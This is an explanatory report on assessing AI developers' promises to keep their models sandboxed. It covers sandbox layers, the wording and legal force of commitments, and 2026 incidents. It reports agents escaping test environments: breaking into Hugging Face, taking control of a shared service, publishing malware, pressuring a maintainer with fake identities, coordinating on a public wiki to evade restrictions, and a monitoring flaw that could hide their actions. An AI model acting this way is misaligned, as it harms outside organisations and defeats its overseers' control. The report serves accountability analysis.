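# Judging AI developers' promises to keep their models contained

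## What a sandbox is and why developers make promises about it

In computing, a sandbox is an environment that lets a program reach only the files, machines and networks that the operator allows. Phones run apps in sandboxes. A torch app can switch on the lamp, but it cannot open the owner's photographs without permission, and the phone's operating system enforces that limit whatever the app's code does. Security specialists also use sandboxes to handle suspicious software. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, describes a sandbox as an isolated environment for running security tests or analysing unsafe code in a controlled way.

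Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They put these models in sandboxes to contain them, which means keeping a model's actions inside a stated boundary even if the model tries to cross it. Containment mattered less when models only produced text. Many current models work as agents that run programs, browse and operate software over many steps to finish a task, and an agent that gets past the boundary can affect other people's computers. Several sandboxes failed in 2026. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI models escaped during testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers then made new promises, and by late October OpenAI had committed to training its most capable models without live internet access.

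A commitment is a public statement that a developer will do, or refrain from doing, something. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Developers make commitments about sandboxes because most of the people a failure would hurt are outside the company and cannot inspect the sandbox. Although customers can try out a released chatbot, only a few invited assessors from outside the company can try out the environment where its successor is being trained.

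### The usual layers

OpenAI's account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), lists three layers of isolation for its research systems. The innermost layer restricts which files the program may read, which commands it may run, and which passwords and keys it can use. The middle layer is a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer with its own operating system. The outermost layer is a network boundary, which determines what other machines the cluster of computers can contact. OpenAI's boundary cuts the entire cluster off from the internet.

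A virtual machine, which is a software imitation of a computer, isolates a program more strongly than a container, the lighter alternative. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that containers share the host computer's kernel (the core of its operating system, which controls memory and hardware), while each virtual machine runs its own. A program that exploits a flaw in a shared kernel may be able to take over the host. In a virtual machine, the same flaw gives the program control of only the virtual machine, and it needs a second flaw, in the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host.

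Engineers build a sandbox in layers so that one mistake is not enough to breach it, a practice they call defence in depth. OpenAI said in an August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had designed its network controls so that a single compromised workload or supporting service would not, by itself, open a way to the internet. Layering works only if the layers fail separately. If two layers depend on the same service, a flaw in that service can open both, and the sandbox is then less secure than the number of layers suggests. OpenAI reports that it has been removing potentially vulnerable shared services.

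The security engineer Ashley Kingscote, writing as akingscote (2026), gives a longer list in *Sandboxing and AI*. Its seven layers include limits on computing resources, data protection, and monitoring. He argues that testing hacking ability requires an ecosystem of sandboxes and security systems, while an off-the-shelf product may be enough for a programmer's own coding agent.

OpenAI uses "sandboxes" for the innermost layer in its list and "sandboxed" for its research environments as a whole. When a developer claims that a sandbox contained a model, readers need to know which sense it means. The wider sense is the useful one for judging a promise, because the public cares whether the model got out and hardly cares which layer it got through.

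Monitoring detects an action and alerts someone, who may not respond in time, whereas a sandbox boundary blocks the action. OpenAI has concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models, so a promise of "containment" may rest partly on monitoring.

### Why dangerous abilities end up inside

A developer that wants to know whether a model can break into computers has to let it try somewhere. If the model refuses, the tester doesn't learn what it could do for a user who found a way around the refusal. OpenAI (2026) explained in an August notice on cyber tests by outside partners that some evaluations lower the safeguards on purpose, to measure underlying capability rather than ordinary public behavior. Models in training pose a related problem because they may not yet have completed their safety training, according to OpenAI's October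 account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

The sandbox therefore holds the model when it is least restrained, and a good deal depends on the sandbox working. Business Standard reports that in July the models ran without the usual guardrails because OpenAI had intended them to stay inside the sandbox.

OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, also applies during development. It sets two thresholds. At the "High" level, OpenAI commits not to release a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cyberattack abilities. From then on, OpenAI needed good sandboxes to comply with its own framework as well as to follow good practice.

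### What a sealed sandbox costs

An anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained in September that nearly every post he made on X drew five to ten comments suggesting that the machines be unplugged, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek news report. He took the comments as a sign of how little the public understood about the conditions in which laboratories train and test models. He has a point, though developers can also use it as an excuse.

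Much of the difficulty comes from how the models learn. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grading system scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model needs tools to attempt these tasks. A coding agent has to run code and install software packages, the ready-made components that programmers normally download from public servers. An agent learning to do research on the web has to practise on something that resembles it.

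The people running the experiment need connections too. After July, OpenAI cut back the routes by which its models might reach the internet but, as Business Standard reports, kept some for metrics, logging and authentication (checking the identity of a user or program). Each of these is a possible opening, and when OpenAI set its own AI agents to attack the services, they found vulnerabilities in almost every one. According to InfoCom, the engineer pointed out that thousands of researchers build, modify and test these environments. Adding a tool that one of them needs may open a hole in a boundary that was secure a few days earlier.

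Full physical separation, or air-gapping, would be even more burdensome. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that it would in effect mean moving research teams into the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also doubted that the gain in safety would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, a report on the October change, the engineer was more hopeful about sandboxing in general and considered it tractable.

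OpenAI then adopted a setup that stops short of an air gap. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces the company's statement that it has built an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web on which models can still learn to browse, search and use applications. The agents keep their browsers and coding tools, but the system blocks contact with the live internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* notes that some links to outside networks remain because operating and monitoring the experiments requires them. "No live internet access" therefore describes what the model is supposed to be able to reach, not every connection the system has.

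In August, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from containing its models, and said a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until engineers could move them to the stricter environment. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power of the activity being watched. These are OpenAI's own figures, and it has some reason to make its sacrifices look large, but it is hard to dispute that containment slows research and uses computing power. Developers bear these burdens every day and see no benefit on the days when no model tries to leave, so they are under constant pressure to grant exceptions. Someone reading a commitment should expect exceptions and look for them.

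### Training, evaluation and staff use

Public statements often blur three settings that carry different risks. In training, the model is still changing and its behaviour is least settled. In evaluation, testers measure what it can do, sometimes with safeguards lowered, and an outside partner sometimes runs the test. In internal use, the company's staff do ordinary work with an unreleased model.

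Staff use is the setting most easily overlooked. Isolation there is much looser by design, and a promise to train without the internet does not cover staff use. Employees can give a model access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November post. OpenAI acknowledges that this raises the risk, and says it relies more at this stage on the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as its developer intends), system-level protections and real-time monitoring.

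OpenAI's October policy takes all frontier training off the live internet but, as Diario TI reports, only "most" evaluations. The exceptions could be trivial, or they could include the tests in which a model is trying to hack something. OpenAI's own scheme makes it easier to blur the distinction between training and testing, because it puts both in a single "research" stage, followed by internal and then external deployment.

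Success in one setting is weak evidence of success in another. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) that it had given staff limited use of a model trained for long-running tasks. It paused access after new kinds of failure appeared that its pre-deployment evaluations had not caught.

### Sincerity, competence and checkability

People who argue about these promises often misunderstand each other because they are asking different questions. Some want to know whether the developer sincerely intends to keep its promise, even under pressure from a deadline or a rival. Others want to know whether its engineers can build a boundary that holds against a model skilled at finding holes. Still others are asking whether outsiders could tell whether the promise was being kept.

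A developer can make a promise sincerely but lack the competence to keep it. OpenAI's decision to run its models without guardrails in July looks more like misplaced confidence in the sandbox than bad faith. The two can overlap, since a company can also choose to spend too little on its engineers. A lawsuit that the state of California filed against OpenAI in November makes both complaints. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges a "loss of control" across some 80 incidents and an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The first allegation is about competence, and the evidence for it would be logs and software flaws. Proving the allegation about culture, which concerns sincerity, would take different evidence, such as budgets and internal messages.

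A developer's competence at containment also depends on the model it has to contain. A sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain the next one, so a developer that is good at building sandboxes can still fall behind.

Whether outsiders can check a promise is another separate question, because a company can keep a promise that they have no good reason to believe. In the October statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, OpenAI reported that its attacking agents had found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". That may well be true, but it would also be true if the agents had found routes that were hard to exploit or that the monitors would have noticed. A reader who has only the statement cannot tell whether they found any.

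### The information gap

The public doesn't see the logs and configurations that a developer can check, only the developer's blog post. OpenAI's September failure, for example, began with an incorrect setting in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. An engineer at the company could have looked up that setting, but the public learned of it from OpenAI's disclosure.

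Outside assessors can see some of what a developer knows about its safeguards, but the public sees less. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit organisations that study AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system over the summer. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and OpenAI was entitled to redact sensitive information. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Under agreements announced in November, four assessors are to get some of the access that OpenAI's researchers have. ITPro lists this as access to source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model at stages of its training).

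Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A full description of a sandbox would help attackers, and companies worry that evaluators could pass proprietary information to rivals. But secrecy would protect a careless developer just as well, and outsiders can't tell whether a secretive developer is careful or careless.

The developer's own monitoring also has gaps. METR and Redwood found flaws in it, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. A company's statement that it has seen no escape is therefore about as reliable as its logging.

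Deciding how far to believe a promise starts with its wording: what exactly the developer undertook, for which setting, and what happens if it breaks its word. The record comes next, first on whether the sandboxes held in 2026 and then on whether developers kept their earlier safety promises. Motives come after the record because a company that profits from a promise may still keep it. They include what developers gain and lose commercially from safety claims, what companies and governments want from each other, and how public fear shapes the political response. The remaining questions, before deciding how far to trust the commitment, are what evidence would show that a sandbox works, who can check that evidence, and how independent they are.

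## What has been promised, and what follows if a promise is broken

A containment promise is informative only if some event could show it to be false. For example, a single connection would disprove "No model in training can reach the internet", but nothing that happens in a data centre would contradict "We take containment seriously". Most real promises fall between these two. To judge where a promise falls, a reader can ask which models it covers, in which setting, how strong its verb is, how long it lasts, who decides on exceptions, and what penalty follows a breach.

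### Reading the wording

Developers usually make promises about their "frontier" or "most capable" models, and decide for themselves which models those are. OpenAI's October announcement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, covers "all frontier models during training". That phrase could be read to include or exclude a smaller model trained for hacking, or last year's flagship when engineers retrain it. Laws tend to use a numerical threshold. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, counts a model as frontier if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it, a threshold an auditor can check.

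OpenAI uses both kinds of definition. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices align with Californian and European law, and it uses legal thresholds of computing power. The company's Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently, so the same model could fall under one document but not the other.

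The setting can change how much a promise covers. In its late-August account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote that it disabled internet access "for some tasks", while the October policy is much broader.

Press reports often leave unclear whether a restriction applies to training or evaluation. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* says Anthropic recently disabled live web access for its internal evaluations. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* says Anthropic began restricting internet access for its newest models. This second account omits the setting, and restricting access is not the same as disabling it. Neither report mentions Anthropic's training runs, so neither shows that the company has an offline training policy. Disabling web access for evaluations does address the setting where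 Anthropic had trouble. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* counts four cases in which Claude, Anthropic's model, reached the internet from an evaluation environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation.

Developers' promises range from hopes to statements of fact. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines from September, describes safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe) as an "aspirational north star", a kind of promise that nobody can break. In a policy statement, also from September, OpenAI promised to work with other laboratories on industry standards "with or without government support". A few meetings might satisfy that promise, since it commits OpenAI only to making an effort.

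The company stated its October policy in a weak form and a strong one. In the blog post, it gave the opinion that "the responsible approach is to conduct frontier model training with no internet access". On X, it made a factual claim: "We've removed live internet access for all frontier models during training". The statement on X is the better one to quote back to the company because it is either true or false on the day a reader sees it.

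Statements about design are harder to classify. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* quotes OpenAI as saying its infrastructure is designed to enforce a "strict security boundary" even against "sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". This describes what the engineers set out to build, so after an escape the company could maintain that the design was sound and that somebody had misconfigured the infrastructure. Something similar happened in September, when the DNS escape came weeks after OpenAI said it had designed its network to withstand the compromise of any single service. Readers who took that August statement as a claim about results will think OpenAI broke it, while OpenAI can reply that it was a claim about design.

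A firmly worded promise can also be vague about what it requires. The trade publication SecurityWeek reported in August that OpenAI workloads running code written by a model must now operate in "stronger sandboxes". The word "must" is firm, but even a slight improvement would make a sandbox stronger.

The October policy includes no specific test for when it should end. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI intends to block access until it feels that it has adequate safeguards. It could therefore restore access next week without contradicting what it said. Short reports tend to omit this condition. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, summarised the policy by saying that OpenAI "will no longer allow" access, which sounds permanent.

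Companies' promises to a government may also lapse when that government leaves office. In November 2024, after Donald Trump won the election, reporters asked 16 companies whether they would keep the voluntary AI commitments they had made to President Biden. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* found that only some explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

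Some exceptions are unavoidable, so it matters who grants them. After the July incident, OpenAI halted research runs in which a model could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then reviewed the safety of each workload individually, which required many separate decisions. A promise is easier to check if the company records such decisions, names the office that makes them, and lets someone outside the company read the record.

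OpenAI's post of 18 November describes two ways of stopping a model, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary. Work halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can stop the output of a research workload within 35 seconds of giving the instruction. IT之家 adds that the control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own.

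An assessor could test the 35 seconds with a stopwatch, while most of these promises are harder to test. But the time is measured from the instruction to stop, so it leaves out how long monitors take to notice an escape and, if the automatic stop fails, how long a person takes to decide. The figure also applies only to the model's further output, not to any program that an agent may already have started on somebody else's computer.

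### The Accord and its deadlines

Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic share one containment text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and executives from these five companies and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, amid public alarm about the year's incidents. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

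The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the commitments. Each company will:

- implement "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to stop them accessing technical systems in unintended ways;
- empower an internal team to ensure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
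- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls are operating as intended;
- designate an independent committee of its board to oversee all this and receive reports.

The signatories say they are committed to these steps whether or not any law requires them, and that it may eventually "make sense to codify" them.

The first commitment, on containment, can be read in two ways. Each company promises to implement controls to "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". On a strict reading, a company that had robust controls has kept its word even if a model escaped anyway. Infosecurity Magazine's paraphrase, that companies should themselves ensure that their models do not hack anything, makes the commitment a promise about results, which the same escape would break.

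The commitment covers "training and deployment" but doesn't mention evaluation, the setting in which OpenAI's models escaped in July. A company might accept that testing an unfinished model is part of training, but it would be better to have that in writing. The word "unintended" is also a problem because it makes the company's intention the standard, which outsiders can't observe.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates. The White House statement, as quoted by Reuters, uses firmer wording for some items than for others. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They "committed" to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee meet by that same day to review compliance, so a company whose committee first meets in March will not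 have broken a promise.

The statement gives no completion date for the controls. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes the White House at greater length than Reuters does. According to that quotation, the companies must produce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls by 31 December, so a company can meet the deadline by publishing a plan.

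The wording has also changed since September. The controls must now keep models from accessing systems in "unexpected" ways, rather than "unintended" ways, as in the Accord. A developer that knows its models sometimes try to escape might expect an escape without intending one, so the new wording might not cover it. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls work, but under the December statement the auditor is to "monitor model safety", which could involve more or much less. According to ITPro, OpenAI already presents the outside assessments it announced in November as support for its Accord commitments.

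Google, Meta and xAI signed the Accord, but their signatures do not establish whether they train their models offline. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the commitments "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in what each laboratory is building, but his comment does not settle the question either. Anyone assessing one of these companies should look for the company's own statement about a specific setting. Without one, the company has promised only the Accord's controls.

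| Text | Which models | Setting | Strength of wording | Until when | Who decides on exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy of 23 October, as in ETV Bharat and Business Standard | "All frontier models" | All training, most evaluation | Opinion in the blog post, present fact in the announcement | Until OpenAI judges its safeguards adequate | OpenAI | General law only |
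| OpenAI's post of 18 November, as in 日本時事新聞 and IT之家 | Frontier models | Training offline; staff use may include internet access | Present fact, with a number for stopping output | Open-ended | OpenAI | General law only |
| Anthropic's October change, as in TechCentral.ie | "Newest models" in The New Indian Express | Internal evaluations | A step taken, with no reported undertaking to continue it | Open-ended | Anthropic | General law only |
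| The Accord, as in The Western Journal; covers Google, Meta and xAI too | Each signatory's models | Training and deployment | "Committed", but to "robust" controls | Open-ended | Each company, under a board committee | General law only |
| Dates of 3 December, as in Reuters | As in the Accord | As in the Accord | "Agreed", "committed" or "will aim", depending on the item | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Each company | General law only |

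### One vague sentence rewritten

The Accord's sentence about unintended access could become a claim that somebody could show to be false. The figures here are only illustrations:

> From 31 January 2027 until at least 31 January 2028, no model the company has trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will connect to any computer outside the company's research network during training or evaluation, except to the types of service on a published list. Only the board committee may add to the list, and the company will publish each addition within 14 days. If a model makes any other connection, the company will disclose it within 15 days and stop the affected work until the outside auditor has confirmed the repair.

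The company's network logs could show that it had broken this promise, and so could records held by people with no stake in the company. If a model broke into a website, the site's owner could see from the server's records that the company had broken its promise. Under the original wording, the owner would first have to establish what the company had intended.

A developer could reasonably object that a harmless test connection would break the promise just as an attack would, and that a detailed list of permitted services would help attackers. The rewritten version lists types of service for that second reason. The company could ask for a threshold below which a connection does not count, but it would have to state the threshold so that readers could judge whether it was sensible.

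### Penalties for misleading statements

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Any punishment for breaking it, or for breaking a company's own policy, has to come from general law.

The most obvious tool is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has to show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. The law applies to an internal sandbox indirectly, through what the company tells the public about it, so a developer that has said nothing about containment has not deceived anyone, even if its sandbox is very poor.

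The FTC's 2020 case against the video-calling company Zoom is a useful comparison. The agency alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption while holding keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings. Customers could not inspect Zoom's encryption, just as they cannot inspect OpenAI's research network. But "end-to-end" has a technical meaning, so the agency could compare the phrase with the system. "No live internet access" also has a technical meaning, so an agency could compare it with OpenAI's network in the same way.

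Zoom settled with the FTC, agreeing to run a security programme but paying no fine. Settlements without fines are common because the FTC can seldom fine a company for a first deception. Breaking the resulting order costs far more. Facebook accepted an FTC privacy order in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the agency accused it of violating that order.

The FTC can also act against "unfair" practices, meaning those that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. It has used this power against companies with poor data security. In principle, it could also use it against a developer whose sandbox failed and hurt people outside the company, regardless of what the developer had promised.

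On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and how much it deters companies depends on whether they expect a case to follow. They have some reason to doubt that one will, because the Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a review of existing FTC orders and of FTC investigations begun under the previous administration, to remove those that "unduly burden AI innovation". The 2026 investigation is too recent to fall under that review, but an order resulting from it would face the same political objection.

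Investors can sue under Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. The rule bars misleading statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of shares. The SEC can also sue, and investors must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. The rule matters most for listed companies such as Meta, Nvidia and Google's owner Alphabet, but it also covers private companies that sell shares. This rule, too, applies to what a company says about its sandbox, and only when the facts would matter to an investor. They might well matter, since OpenAI's September escape stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

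A court might treat specific containment promises differently from general ones, as a judge did in 2024 in the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had breached. The judge let the SEC pursue a fraud claim over a security statement on the company's website, which made specific assertions about matters such as passwords and access controls. He dismissed the claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts because he considered their general assurances puffery, too vague for an investor to rely on. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in 2025, so no court decided whether the website statement was fraudulent.

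### Laws written for AI developers

California's SB 53 covers more of what a developer does internally. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must address internal use of the developer's models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

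SB 53 covers a sandbox that only the company uses, but its threshold is high. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face may fall well below that. California is nevertheless suing OpenAI over that incident and others, and the case may show how much authority a state has over a company's testing.

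A promise's legal force also depends on which document it appears in. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework, and a blog post is not automatically part of that framework. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework five months before the offline policy, and acknowledges in it that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. To find out whether the offline policy is binding in this way, readers can check whether OpenAI has since added it to the framework. If not, the duty to follow the framework does not cover the policy, though the ban on misleading statements may still apply.

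New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the Californian model and covers internal use on broadly similar terms. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for a repeated violation. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An audit could cover a sandbox before anything goes wrong, if the auditor examines internal use as well as released products.

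The European Union can impose the largest fines of these. Under the AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model faces fines of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the European Commission has been able to levy them since August 2026. It is unclear whether the fines cover what happens in a sandbox. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which seems to exclude an unreleased model's sandbox. But the provider of a highly capable model must also assess and reduce serious risks from the model's development. The Commission is most likely to be able to act if the company later sells the model in Europe, when it could ask how the company had handled the model beforehand. The fines may not apply to a model that never leaves the company.

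The EU's voluntary code of practice adds some detail and helps developers show that they comply. Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

### Whether public promises are enforceable

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the Accord could be enforced to some extent even though it is voluntary. Because the companies announced their commitments publicly, the FTC could treat a breach as deception. A memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI also counts the FTC's consumer-protection powers among the more promising tools for overseeing AI without new legislation. Cato adds that courts could, more slowly, come to regard the Accord as the industry's customary standard and hold even companies that never signed it to its terms.

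The main objection, from the same Cato analysis, is that nobody has settled which agency or document determines whether a company's controls are "robust", or whether a good audit protects the company from legal action. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the Accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing. A company can therefore describe whatever controls it has as robust, and the FTC would struggle to prove the description false. Cato also worries that the executive has wide latitude to punish a company with little justification if nobody has defined the sanctions or their limits.

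There is a good case that statements of fact and tasks with a deadline can be enforced. If a signatory has no external auditor on 1 January 2027, it has missed its deadline. OpenAI says it has removed live internet access from all frontier training. If its logs showed otherwise, the FTC would have a plausible deception case, though it would still have to show that customers cared about the claim. The case is weak for the Accord's central commitment to robust controls, because enforcing it would require a definition of "robust". There is no realistic case for enforcing a board meeting that the companies only aim to hold.

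A company buying access to a model can ask the developer to put a specific containment promise in the contract, with a term that lets the customer cancel or collect a payment if the developer breaks it. The customer then doesn't have to wait for a regulator, and a court can enforce the contract without deciding whether anyone was deceived. But the customer still needs a way to find out about the breach.

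Enforcement through deception law also gives developers a reason to be vague. If regulators can punish only specific claims, a developer that publishes a number takes a risk that a vaguer rival avoids, so a prudent company lawyer will remove the specifics. SB 53 partly corrects for this by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but it leaves them considerable freedom over how precisely they write it.

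## Whether the sandboxes held in 2026

Nobody can enforce a containment promise without knowing that a model has crossed the boundary. Developers volunteered that news in four of eight well-documented cases from 2026. In the other four, it first came from a victim, an outside investigation, a government, or a company answering a reporter's questions.

Several sandboxes failed. But in two of the eight cases, on a German wiki and an Australian government portal, OpenAI had given its agents access to the web, so they did not have to break out of a sandbox to reach those sites. Those two cases are useful for judging how quickly OpenAI discloses problems, but they are weak evidence of how strong its sandboxes are.

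### Hugging Face

OpenAI says in its technical report on the July incident that hacking tests were meant to be isolated from its internal systems and the public internet. Agents got software packages through an internal service that many tests shared. OpenAI still writes in a heading that such tests "were conducted in a secure environment", but it must mean the environment's design, since most of the report is about how agents defeated the isolation.

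The problems began on 8 May, two months before the break-in, when an agent in a training run got stuck on a task that it could not complete offline and tried to reach the internet through the shared service. It failed, but other agents had succeeded by 26 May. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the service to exchange messages with other agents, and also saw some forbidden internet access.

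On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a hacking test. The on-call team advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the shared service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, fixed the flaws they had found and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents were on the public internet again, and they then exploited another previously unknown flaw.

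The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its own systems. The report treats that attack as separate from the Hugging Face break-in, but the alert led OpenAI to discover who was responsible for the break-in. Investigators made the connection on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

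OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The monitoring tool worked on 27 June, but people decided to carry on. So when a developer says it monitors its sandboxes, it is worth asking who must respond to an alert and whether that person has to stop the test.

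### One contractor and several developers

Anthropic started searching its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six runs, across three incidents, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Those three incidents are among the four cases that Infosecurity Magazine later counted.

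Irregular, a security company that runs tests for several developers, had supplied the test environment. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open and neither company knew. In the most serious incident, Claude extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

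Anthropic evidently believed its description of the test, since it had no reason to give the model a false one. But the description was already wrong in April, when the earliest incidents occurred, and Anthropic did not find out until late July. A developer's honest belief that a sandbox is sealed is weak evidence that it is, unless someone has checked recently.

According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), models from two more developers hacked other companies during tests that Irregular ran. Meta disclosed on 5 August that a "misconfiguration" had let one of its models reach the internet and hack another company. Irregular's spokesperson said this was the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. The model had guessed passwords in one case and found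 credentials in a public repository in the other two. It is unclear whether the same misconfiguration caused the Google incidents.

The failures at Anthropic and Meta are not independent evidence of careless developers, because one error at their supplier, Irregular, explains both. But their reliance on that supplier is also a weakness. A promise about "our infrastructure" may not cover the place where the riskiest tests happen. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped, and any of Irregular's clients could have asked for this check.

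The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has had similar trouble. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that an institute study found unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. The Associated Press describes one of the institute's summer tests, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 was supposed to break into a simulated network. Instead, the model created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to accept malware. Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was dealing with real people. The institute has no product to launch, so commercial haste cannot fully explain why test environments fail to contain models.

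### Agents that had permission to use the web

From May, OpenAI agents working on web-research tasks used DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, as a message board. *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* (Outlook Business) reports more than 15,000 edits, citing a Reuters investigation. The agents shared ways to complete their tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. When a moderator began deleting their pages in June, the agents made backups. The programmer Simon Willison remarks that these agents had "(supposedly) controlled access to the Web" (Willison 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*).

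Outside researchers discovered the activity in late August, and Reuters published the story on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed it the next day. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) says that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026), the researchers suspect that the company knew in June, because visitors from addresses associated with OpenAI appeared on the wiki that month and the agents' posts then fell sharply. This evidence makes their suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it.

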